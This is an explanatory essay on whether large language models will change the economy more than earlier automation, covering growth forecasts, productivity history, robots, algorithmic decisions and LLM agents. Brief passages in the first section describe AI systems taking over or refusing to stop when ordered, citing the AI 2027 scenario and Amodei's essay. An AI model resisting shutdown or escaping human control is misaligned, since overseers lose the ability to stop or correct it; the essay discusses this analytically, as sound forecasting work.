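# Will large language models change the world more than earlier automation did? How to judge the forecasts

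## The forecasts, and how to state one so that it can be checked

A large language model is a statistical model trained on very large bodies of text. It produces text and computer code, and it can also take actions when developers connect it to tools such as a web browser or a company's databases. An agent is a language model that uses such tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human intervention. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on large language models.

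Software took over much work long before large language models appeared. Payroll programs follow fixed rules, airlines assign crews with optimisation programs, and banks score loan applicants with narrow prediction models. These are all examples of earlier algorithmic automation, in which engineers built each system for one kind of decision or task. A task is a unit of work that either a person or a machine can do, and a job is a bundle of tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives reviewing a contract and taking a patient's history as examples of tasks.

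People disagree about whether language models continue that history or break with it. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) describes the two camps. In one, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a technology like electricity, the car and the internet. Economists call these general-purpose technologies, meaning that the whole economy uses them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. Their effects depend on diffusion, which is their spread into actual use, including the reorganisation of work around them. The other camp expects AI systems to build better AI systems until they produce superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and expects this to affect society in unprecedented ways.

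This debate mixes two questions. The first is whether language models change the economy on a different scale than earlier automation did. The second is about power, which is the ability to change what happens in the world, including against the wishes of others. A system's capability is what it can do when someone gives it a task and the means to do it. Critics complain that forecasters skip the steps by which capability would become control, and the complaint applies to the economic forecasts too. The "missing mechanism" is the unstated steps between what an AI system can do and the economic change or control that someone expects from it.

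### Levels, growth rates and three thresholds

The claim that language models are "epochally more transformative" than earlier automation doesn't specify anything to measure. Economic growth is the obvious candidate, because the record is long and surprisingly steady. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period in which electric power, the mainframe and the internet all arrived. If language models keep growth at 2 percent, they will have matched those technologies, which would still be a substantial effect. A far more transformative technology should raise growth well above 2 percent and keep it there.

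Jones also explains why very impressive machines can have so little effect. People now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. That decision is a weak link, an essential task that limits total output however cheap the other tasks become.

Anyone who forecasts faster growth has to say how long it will last, because a one-time rise in output can look like a lasting increase in growth for years. Cunningham's compendium of published forecasts, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), summarises a 2023 calculation by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek that separates the two. They supposed that generative AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work is about 60 percent of the economy, so output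 rises by 18 percent. Spread over ten years, that rise adds about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth and then stops. They then supposed that better-equipped researchers also raise the growth rate itself by one percentage point permanently. This extra point takes about 17 years to contribute as much as the one-time rise. Over twenty years, productivity rises by about a third on their baseline and by nearly 60 percent with the one-time rise alone. With both effects, it almost doubles.

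Small differences in the growth rate compound into large differences in output. At an annual growth rate *g*, output after *n* years is (1 + *g*)ⁿ times its starting level, and it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.22 |
| 4% | 17.7 | 1.48 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 1.63 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
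| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then working out the annual growth rate. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they note that becoming twice as rich in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as they are today. Growth will not jump overnight, and each slow year at the start raises the rate needed later. If the economy is to double in 15 years but grows at 2 percent for the first five, it must grow at 6.1 percent for the remaining ten.

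Three thresholds cover most of the argument:

- US growth stays near its long average of 2 percent.
- It reaches 4 to 5 percent. Moll and Imas call this a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than double digits, and they add that it would be massive.
- It passes 10 percent.

The middle threshold has a recent precedent. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle recalls that the spread of broadband added about one point to US growth in the late 1990s and took it to around 5 percent, though that boom lasted only a few years. The only precedents for growth above 10 percent are economies that were catching up with richer ones. Coyle compares a 15 percent rate to China's growth during its long rise out of poverty, though China averaged nearer 10 percent. China could import methods that other countries had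 already invented, while the United States would have to invent its own.

A threshold needs to specify both the measure and the period. The 2 percent in the long US record is growth in output per person; total output also rises with population. A single year is a poor test because economies rebound. US output grew by about 6 percent in 2021 as businesses reopened after the pandemic, a rise that no one attributes to AI. A five-year average is much less likely to cross a threshold by chance. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, also misses some of what people gain from a new technology, as Moll and Imas concede. Someone who expects a transformation that GDP will not show can still set a threshold for a different measure, such as the share of adults in work or the share of wealth that the richest tenth own.

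None of these numbers measures who decides. An economy could grow by 15 percent a year while voters, owners and courts keep every power they have now, and AI systems could gain control of an army or a government in a year of ordinary growth. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and lists the danger that this country seizes control separately from the disruption it would cause by trading peacefully. He does connect the two at one point, where he says that people whose work the economy no longer needs may also lose their political influence. Loss of control still needs its own test, and a workable one is whether the people with authority over a system can still overrule it, stop it or take a decision back. They might lose that ability through a takeover, in which AI systems gain control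 against their wishes, or through a handover, in which people or institutions give decisions to AI systems, deliberately or by degrees, until they can no longer take them back.

### The range of forecasts

The high forecasts put possible economic growth at 10 percent a year or more. Moll and Imas report that Amodei said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. His own essay from the month before said that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent "may be possible". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that growth could reach 30 percent a year and beyond in the coming decade. He at least explains how this would happen. In Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, AI systems match the best AI researchers by about the end of 2027, millions of copies then compress a decade of progress into a year or less, and the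 resulting superintelligence solves robotics and sets off an industrial explosion. Every step is open to dispute, and Aschenbrenner himself discusses several bottlenecks, but because he states the steps, readers can assess each one.

Most economists' figures in Cunningham's compendium are lower by a factor of ten or more. In April 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add at most 0.71 percent to total factor productivity over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. (Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain.) The Penn Wharton Budget Model team estimated 0.15 points a year in September 2025, and economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated 0.2 for Europe in April 2025. An OECD team estimated 0.25 to 0.6 for the United States in December 2024, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.68 to 1.3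 in June 2024. The earliest of these estimates, from Goldman Sachs in March 2023, was 1.5.

A reader comparing these numbers should first check the units. Most are additions to growth, but some are total growth rates, and the places and quantities differ. Cunningham himself lists Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 18 percent and the research group Epoch AI's 30 percent in a column for extra growth, although his summaries describe both as total growth. The slip hardly matters for forecasts that high, but it would for lower ones. The compendium lists 2.5 points of *extra* growth for economists at the Bank for International Settlements. The median forecast in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey led by Ezra Karger, is 2.5 percent *total* growth. Against the usual medium-run baseline of 2.0 percent, that is 0.5 points of extra growth, a fifth of the bank economists' figure.

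Epoch's 30 percent figure needs a second caution because it is the output of a model called GATE under its default settings, and the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not personally predict it. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median date for US growth above 5 percent is between 2055 and 2060.

The forecasts do not divide neatly into high ones from technologists and low ones from economists. Karger's team surveyed academic economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public, and the median in every group was 2.5 percent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted 3 to 5 percent in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*. Korinek and Suh, whose scenario of full automation within 20 years gives the 18 percent, are economists. A low forecast does not imply indifference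 either. In July 2026 Brynjolfsson and other economists published a statement titled "We Must Act Now", which Axios reported had more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. The very high forecasts come from particular people and models, and are not the settled view of everyone who builds AI.

### Why argument has not closed the gap

A real gap remains despite deliberate attempts to close it. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (August 2026) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 AI experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. One question asked for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster initially said 5 percent and the median AI expert 25 percent. Participants then read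 each other's arguments, and the organisers rewarded those who correctly predicted the other group's answers, because they thought this required understanding the other side. By the end, the experts' median was unchanged and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, who each spent between 20 and 80 hours learning to state their opponents' case to the opponents' satisfaction. They did not converge either. This result is weaker evidence about growth than the article makes it look, because the participants were debating the dangers of AI rather than growth. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

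According to the article, the disagreement persists because the arguments are weak and the starting beliefs are far apart. A belief of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19, and a belief of 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose new evidence is twice as likely to appear if explosive growth is coming as if it is not. The sceptic should move from 5 to about 10 percent and the believer from 25 to 40, and both can feel that they have been reasonable. To bring the sceptic up to 25 percent, the evidence would have to be more than six times as likely if explosive growth is coming. Economic models do not supply evidence of that strength. The article's example is a 2026 model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which growth exceeds 20 percent under some assumptions and continues as usual under others, so each reader finds a result that fits the assumptions they already held.

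The article's author admits that it is somewhat circular to call arguments weak because they fail to persuade. Moll and Imas offer a different explanation, at least for one side: people who watch AI transform their own workplace may extrapolate from it to the whole economy, and some may have motives to believe what they believe. Both accounts may be partly right. But in the survey by Karger's team, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), disagreement about AI capabilities accounts for only 5.2 percent of the variance in forecasts. Nearly all of the variance remains when everyone assumes the same AI. Even when asked to suppose extremely rapid progress by 2030, the experts forecast growth of just 3.5 percent a year by 2050 and roughly 10 million fewer jobs. The disagreement over growth is therefore mostly about how AI capabilities turn into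 economic output, and the arguments tend to leave that mechanism out.

People can check intermediate steps in the forecasts long before 2100. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the range of forecasts at 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year and traces the spread to three assumptions. Each assumption has consequences that economists can already test.

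### Forecasts that cannot fail, and two that can

The usual mistake is to leave out the date, the quantity or the causal step, which is easy to miss because such forecasts often sound bold. Moll and Imas quote Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advises "pricing in economic doublings" for the 2030s. They read this as growth of 100 percent a year, but the phrase fits any number of doublings above one. Two in a decade would mean growth of 15 percent a year and three would mean 23 percent, while one every year would multiply output about a thousandfold by the decade's end. Almost any boom could therefore be counted later as confirming the forecast.

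A forecast that gives a direction but no speed causes the same trouble. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out the superintelligence view as three claims, about self-improving AI, superintelligence and rapid transformation, and observes that each combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. A forecaster can be right about the direction and wrong about the timing by forty years. If critics object to the date, the forecaster may be tempted to defend the direction instead, which leaves the disagreement about the date unresolved.

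Amodei's essay is more careful, but it leaves out details a reader would need to check its forecast. He defines the capability as AI that is better than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then writes that advances in research, manufacturing, supply chains and finance are "almost guaranteed" to bring much faster growth, and offers 10 to 20 percent as a possibility. He also answers the objection that companies will be slow to adopt AI by saying that start-ups will help the slow ones or replace them. This outlines a mechanism, but he gives no amount for any part of it and no year by which growth should have reached 10 percent. To find such gaps, a reader can ask what the statistics would have to show, and by when, for the forecaster to admit being wrong.

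Moll has a bet on record that can be checked because it fixes the quantity, the country and the deadline. He wins if US real GDP per person grows by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The threshold is generous to him because he would win even if growth reached 12 percent, which would show that the 4 to 5 percent he and Imas consider reasonable was far too low. Conditions need to be stated as carefully as thresholds. Clancy's *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* reports on his 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu. Clancy thought growth of 20 percent or more unlikely, while Besiroglu thought it likely *if* someone develops AI that can do every kind of human mental work. Ordinary growth in 2035 would not refute Besiroglu unless such AI existed by then, so anyone checking his forecast has to check both growth and whether that AI exists.

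Two forecasts are enough for the remaining tests. One is growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. This is far above the economists' estimates but well below Aschenbrenner's 30 percent, so evidence against it also counts against his forecast, while evidence against 30 percent would not rule it out. Amodei's essay gives no deadline, but Moll and Imas's horizon of 10 to 15 years is a fair one. A testable version of the forecast is that in some five-year period ending by 2041, US output per person will grow by at least 10 percent a year on average, with AI as the main cause. Anyone who makes this forecast should also say how growth will reach that rate. If it rises steadily by one percentage point a year from 2 percent, it will pass 5 percent in the fourth year and reach 10 percent in the eighth. If it is supposed to jump, the forecaster should explain what would trigger the jump.

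The other test case, *AI 2027*, concerns control. In this scenario, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, AI systems take over the work of AI research and people lose control of them. It reached a wide audience through interviews such as Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), and Korinek and colleagues place it among the extreme accounts of AI-driven growth. *AI 2027* is a useful test case because it gives an order of events and dates soon enough to compare with what happens. It describes only one possible path, however, so a missed date does not show that people will keep control of AI. The outcome to look for is that the people responsible for an AI system order it to stop, it carries on, and nobody can make it stop.

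## What earlier automation changed

To judge whether language models will change the world more than earlier automation did, we need a measure of what earlier automation changed. Economists have estimated its effect on output, jobs and wages. Software also took over decisions, such as which loans to approve and when to sell shares, and that shift matters for forecasts about control.

### Electric motors and computers

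Electricity, which people often compare with AI, took about forty years to make factories much more productive. In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and that a breakdown could stop the whole factory. The machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts.

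Factories probably began to drive machinery with electricity in 1883, and at first they changed only the source of the power. In 1895, a single motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, turned the old shafts and ran 1,200 looms. Engineers later divided machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, and eventually put a motor on every machine. This last arrangement, called unit drive, let managers place machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest.

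Around 1900, steam engines made up about 80 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery. By 1929, electric motors made up 78 percent. Output per hour in US manufacturing grew by 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 percent a year afterwards, and the index that Devine reproduces implies about 5.6 percent a year in the 1920s alone. Output per unit of capital halved in the forty years to 1919, then rose by half in the next ten. The moving assembly line also contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from electricity's because unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, made the new layouts practical.

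The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to old factories that still worked. In a passage that Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes, he argues that replacing serviceable plants built for steam and water power was unprofitable. The owner of a steam-driven mill had to weigh the full cost of a new factory against only the running cost of the old one, so even a much better design might not be worth building. David drew an explicit parallel with computers in *Computer and Dynamo*.

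In 1987 the economist Robert Solow described a puzzle, writing, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, US output per hour grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2 percent a year from 1979 to 1997, when businesses were buying many computers. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviewed the usual explanations. One of the simplest was that computers were still a small share of the economy and of its capital, so even very fast improvement in them had little effect on overall productivity.

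The gains from computers arrived in the second half of the 1990s, when growth in output per hour rose by about one percentage point. The Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed roughly two thirds of the rise to the production and use of information technology. The surge faded in the mid-2000s, so computers raised the economy's growth rate for only about a decade, though they left it permanently richer.

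Both histories make it easy to compare a mature technology with a new one by mistake. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so four years later it is fairer to compare it with electric motors in about 1887 rather than 1929. In late 1886 the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower had been on sale for a year, and about 250 of them were running in American cities. A sceptic who finds little effect of language models in today's productivity figures would have found even less for electricity at the same age. An enthusiast who expects a repeat of the 1920s should say what reorganisation of work will have the effect that unit drive had, and when. The mistake is easy to spot because the comparison gives dates for only one of the technologies, or for neither.

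### Rules, robots and jobs

Computers affected some kinds of work more than others. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave the standard explanation in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003): a computer could take over a task if a programmer could write it down as explicit rules. Programmers could do this for bookkeeping and repetitive assembly, but not for legal writing or managing people, because those who do such work well cannot fully state the rules they follow. Cheaper computing made these workers more useful by giving them more and better information.

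The three economists tested this with US government ratings of what each occupation involves, from 1960 to 1998. Industries that adopted computers faster also moved workers faster from routine tasks towards problem-solving and communication. The same shift appeared among workers with the same education and within single occupations, so it did not come only from clerks losing their jobs and managers gaining them. They estimated that this shift accounted for about 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. But their dividing line depended on the methods of the time. They listed truck driving as a task with little scope for computers, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities.

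Industrial robots are a narrower case, but their effects have been measured more directly. MIT Sloan describes them as reprogrammable machines that weld, paint or pack without an operator, and reports that their number in the United States quadrupled between 1993 and 2007, to one for every thousand workers. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared local labour markets that were more and less exposed to robots, and checked that employment and wages in the most exposed areas were not already following a different trend before 1990. They found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent.

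The country had only about one robot per thousand workers by 2007, so those figures are also a fair estimate of the total national effect up to then. The national loss was about three jobs per robot. In the 2017 version of the study, Acemoglu and Restrepo linked each new robot to 5.6 fewer jobs in its own area. The local loss is larger because other areas gain from the cheaper goods. Robots could therefore seriously harm a car-making town while national employment hardly changed.

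### How much growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how much automation of all kinds has added to growth in the United States since 1950, which neither of the studies above does. They treat production as a fixed set of tasks, all of them weak links. Either labour or capital (machines and software) can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper.

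Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and processes 60 invoices in that time, or 50 cents each. A machine that costs $60 an hour and processes 100 invoices is more expensive, at 60 cents each, so the firm keeps the clerk. When a better machine processes 120 invoices an hour for the same $60, the cost per invoice is equal and the firm is ready to switch, but switching at that point saves it nothing.

The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US private business, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. At that rate, if wages and machine prices stayed the same, after twenty years the machine would process an invoice for about half the cost of the clerk. This assumes that machines improve gradually. If a machine is already far cheaper than the worker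 when it first becomes available, the firm gains at once.

For the whole economy, the same idea gives a short formula:

growth in total factor productivity = baseline + (capital's share of income × machines' lead over people)

The baseline is the growth that comes from people's own improvement and all other sources of productivity. The lead of machines over people, 3.6 points, is multiplied by capital's share of income, which averaged 35 percent. With a baseline of −0.1, the formula gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year, which matches the growth in the official statistics. On these numbers, the lead explains all of that growth.

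Jones and Tonetti then imagine that firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. This is because as machines do a task more cheaply, it takes up a smaller share of costs, so further improvements matter less. In reality, growth continued because firms kept moving new tasks to machines. Without that, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, compared with an actual 42 percent in 2023.

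The share of growth that came from automation therefore depends on what counts as automation and on the starting year. The share is zero if automation means only the moment a task switches from workers to machines, and 87 percent if it includes all the later improvement of the machines on newly automated tasks. If automation had stopped in 1987, car manufacturing would have lost 57 percent of its productivity growth by 2017, retail and software 50 percent each, and computer manufacturing 20 percent. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half".

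### How firm the 87 percent is

The official statistics contain everything this calculation requires except the share of tasks that machines do. To get that share, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector that people could do in principle and that already existed in 1950. They then asked it to estimate how far firms had automated each task in different years. Its estimates for private business averaged 33 percent in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means that machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

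This rate affects the result through a single subtraction. When machines take over some tasks, workers concentrate on the rest, and this alone raises labour productivity by the automation rate divided by (1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With σ at 0.3, that is 1.7 / 0.7, or 2.4 percent a year. Subtracting this from the measured growth in labour productivity, which was 2.3 percent in the form the model uses, leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent. The model attributes any growth that the baseline does not explain to automation.

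The subtraction also relies on the assumption that the tasks firms automate next use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard. If the assumption holds, the baseline in the table below is a maximum and the other two columns are minimums.

| Assumption | Baseline growth per year (at most) | Machines' lead per year (at least) | Growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 (at least) |
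|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 1.1% | 0.1 points | not given |

A loss of 134 percent means that productivity would have fallen without further automation. That was the main result in January 2026, when Jones and Tonetti presented the work with σ at 0.5. By March they had moved to 0.3, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critique from July, discusses the model with 0.2. Two kinds of evidence support a low σ. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and in this model those values are an upper limit for σ. The share of business income that goes to computers has also fallen, from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously.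 We would expect this if extra computing is a poor substitute for the other things production needs.

The more troubling bottom row assumes that ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true one. The machines' lead then shrinks to 0.1 points a year, and Jones and Tonetti leave the last cell blank. Their formula would put the minimum loss at no more than 0.04 points of growth a year, or under 4 percent of the total. Because this figure is only a minimum, automation could still have contributed much, but the method could no longer show it. The range from 57 to 134 percent therefore understates the uncertainty.

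An error of that size is possible. Histories of an industry cover the machines that arrived more fully than the work that stayed the same, and a language model trained on them may share that bias. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimate the key "weak link" in their results, and they plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. Until someone checks the rate against historical records, the safe reading is that automation probably produced more than half of productivity growth since 1950, and the exact figure of 87 percent deserves little weight.

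Critics of the model mostly accept its estimate of the effects of earlier automation but dispute its use for the future. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, calls the accounting very reasonable but doubts that people and machines just replace each other within a task, since many people use AI to do a task jointly. Bayesian Investor points out that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show any break that recent AI has caused.

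Jones suggests that electricity, engines and semiconductors may have kept growth from slowing down, and Conversable Economist (2026) likewise suggests that the US may have needed all of these inventions just to stay at 2 percent. If the 87 percent estimate is right, productivity in private business would have risen by only about an eighth between 1950 and 2023 without further automation, but it actually more than doubled. Some readers take the long record of 2 percent growth as proof that automation did nothing, but it shows only that no single technology pushed growth above its trend for long. To say what a technology contributed, one also has to estimate how growth would have gone without it.

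### Decisions that software already made

Earlier software took over many decisions from people, a change that growth figures do not measure. The most closely studied case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it in a joint report that September. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its staff had set the program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

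High-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster even though few buyers were keeping the contracts. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The futures price fell by more than 5 percent in under five minutes, and at its lowest the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points for the day. Some shares briefly traded for a cent.

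An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. US prosecutors later also blamed a London trader, Navinder Sarao, whose software had placed large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

People had only partial control during the flash crash, if control means being able to stop a system or reverse its decisions. The exchanges reversed trades afterwards, but no person acted in time during the crash, and the pause that worked was automatic. People still had authority over the market but could not use it as fast as the market moved. Regulators responded by adding more automatic pauses, for individual shares.

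Other programs made decisions more slowly and gave their owners more lasting power. In the United States, Fair Isaac introduced its general credit score in 1989, and in 1995 the two big mortgage buyers, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, told lenders to use it. A lender can set a minimum score and have software turn down applicants below it without a loan officer reading the file. If the lender raises the minimum from 620 to 640, the software starts refusing everyone in between that same day. Managers who had to persuade thousands of loan officers could not have changed policy as quickly or uniformly. Applicants still have some protection, because US law requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal.

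Social media companies have similar power over what people read. Their software scores every post a user might see and shows the highest-scoring posts first, and employees choose what counts towards the score. In 2021 *The Washington Post* reported, based on leaked documents, that in 2017 Facebook had started counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Staff found that posts that drew angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. A few employees could therefore change what about two billion people saw by editing a number that users had no way of knowing existed.

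In warehouses, software assigns workers the next item to fetch and measures how fast they work. *The Verge* reported in 2019 that Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year for low productivity, and that its system could generate warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input. Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system. The company still set the target, and a dismissal now went ahead unless a supervisor intervened, whereas previously a supervisor had to initiate it.

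In these cases, loan officers, editors and supervisors lost power to the smaller number of people who chose the cut-off, the weights or the target. Written rules in a bureaucracy similarly give power to the people who write them. The programs, each built for a single kind of decision, gained no power themselves.

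## What language models add to earlier automation

The programs that set credit cut-offs and ranked posts each made one kind of decision. An insurance claim requires several kinds, so following one claim through different software shows which decisions the older programs can't make.

Suppose a homeowner emails her insurer that a pipe under the kitchen sink burst while she was away. She attaches six photos, a plumber's invoice for $400, and a quote of $6,100 for a new floor and cabinets. Her policy covers sudden leaks, excludes gradual ones, and has a $500 deductible, so a valid claim would pay $6,000. But the plumber wrote "corroded joint" on the invoice, which suggests the pipe had been leaking for months.

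The table compares a rule-based system, a prediction model that estimates the chance of fraud from past claims, and a language-model agent that can use the insurer's email and records.

| Step | Rule-based system | Prediction model | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the claim form from the email, invoice and photos | No | Only with a separate model for each type of document | Yes |
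| Check the policy dates and subtract the deductible | Yes, exactly | No | Yes, most safely by running the rule-based system |
| Estimate the chance of fraud | Only from a fixed list of warning signs | Yes | Yes, most safely by running the prediction model |
| Spot that "corroded joint" conflicts with "burst" | Only if a programmer foresaw it | No | Usually |
| Ask the plumber about it and interpret the reply | Standard letter only | No | Yes |
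| Look behind the cabinets | No | No | No |
| Pay the claim | Yes, within limits that staff set | No | Yes, within limits that staff set |

The agent works best here when it uses the older programs, because the rule-based system always subtracts correctly and the insurer can test the fraud model on thousands of past claims. The agent itself mostly does the work between those programs, which people used to do.

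People often exaggerate what is new about language models by comparing them only with rule-based software, such as payroll programs, and leaving out the prediction models that came in between. A fairer method is to ask, for each proposed difference, whether any earlier software could do the same thing. The difference is one of degree if earlier software could do it at a higher cost, and one of kind if no earlier software could do it at any cost.

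### Learning what nobody could write down

Autor, Levy and Murnane's distinction between routine and other tasks was based on an obstacle that economists call Polanyi's paradox. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced claims handler, for example, may sense that something is wrong with a story without being able to say why, so no programmer can turn her judgment into rules.

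Machine learning gets around this obstacle by using examples instead of rules. To train a language model, developers feed it text and have it assign probabilities to possible next words. They adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the word that actually came next becomes more likely. Training on trillions of words builds up patterns in the model that nobody wrote down as rules. Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, compares the method to the autoregressive models economists use to forecast a series, such as a share price, from its own past values.

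This differs in kind from rule-based software, but the difference from the fraud model, which also learned from examples, is closer to one of degree. The fraud model needed thousands of claims that investigators had already marked as honest or fraudulent, and it learned from them only how to tell the two apart. A language model can learn about leaks from repair manuals, court judgments and complaints that people wrote for other purposes.

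A language model still needs records that people have left. To test how much it differs from earlier automation, an insurer could pick tasks for which it has neither written rules nor labelled examples, and compare a model's work with that of experienced staff. If the model does well only where an archive of similar cases exists, it is little more than a better prediction model.

### One model for many tasks

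*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes a trade-off between generality, accuracy and simplicity that forced earlier designers to give something up. A credit-risk model, for example, is accurate and easy to use but isn't designed to summarise a conference call. BloombergGPT, a language model that Bloomberg trained largely on financial text, beat the more general GPT-3 on financial tasks but did worse outside finance. The larger GPT-4 later beat BloombergGPT on financial tasks while remaining general.

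Hasan and colleagues do not think this abolished the trade-off. They write it as *S* = 1 − (*A*^α + *G*^α)^β, where *A* is accuracy, *G* is generality and *S* is the simplicity of the whole system, including the parts that users never see. With illustrative values of α = 2, β = 1 and *S* = 0.36, a narrow model with generality of 0.1 can reach accuracy of 0.79. Raising its generality to 0.6 lowers its accuracy to 0.53. But if the designers let simplicity fall to zero, accuracy at the same generality rises to 0.80. GPT-4's designers made this kind of trade, and users barely noticed the extra complexity because they still just typed into a box.

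At the bank Morgan Stanley, a tool called Debrief writes up a client meeting in seconds, a job that used to take an adviser 30 minutes. The complexity is in what supports the tool: data pipelines that satisfy regulators, procedures for managing the model's risks, and a group of specialists who oversee it.

If one model serves many tasks, people should need less help from colleagues. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, looked for this in 117,211 papers from the journal *PLOS ONE*, which lists what each author did. After ChatGPT's release, fewer authors took part in each task than the earlier trend implied. Each author also did a narrower range of tasks, which is surprising if the tool helps with many tasks. The changes were concentrated in new teams, while people who had worked together before mostly divided the work as before. The study compares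 periods before and after the release, so other changes in science since 2022 may explain part of the result.

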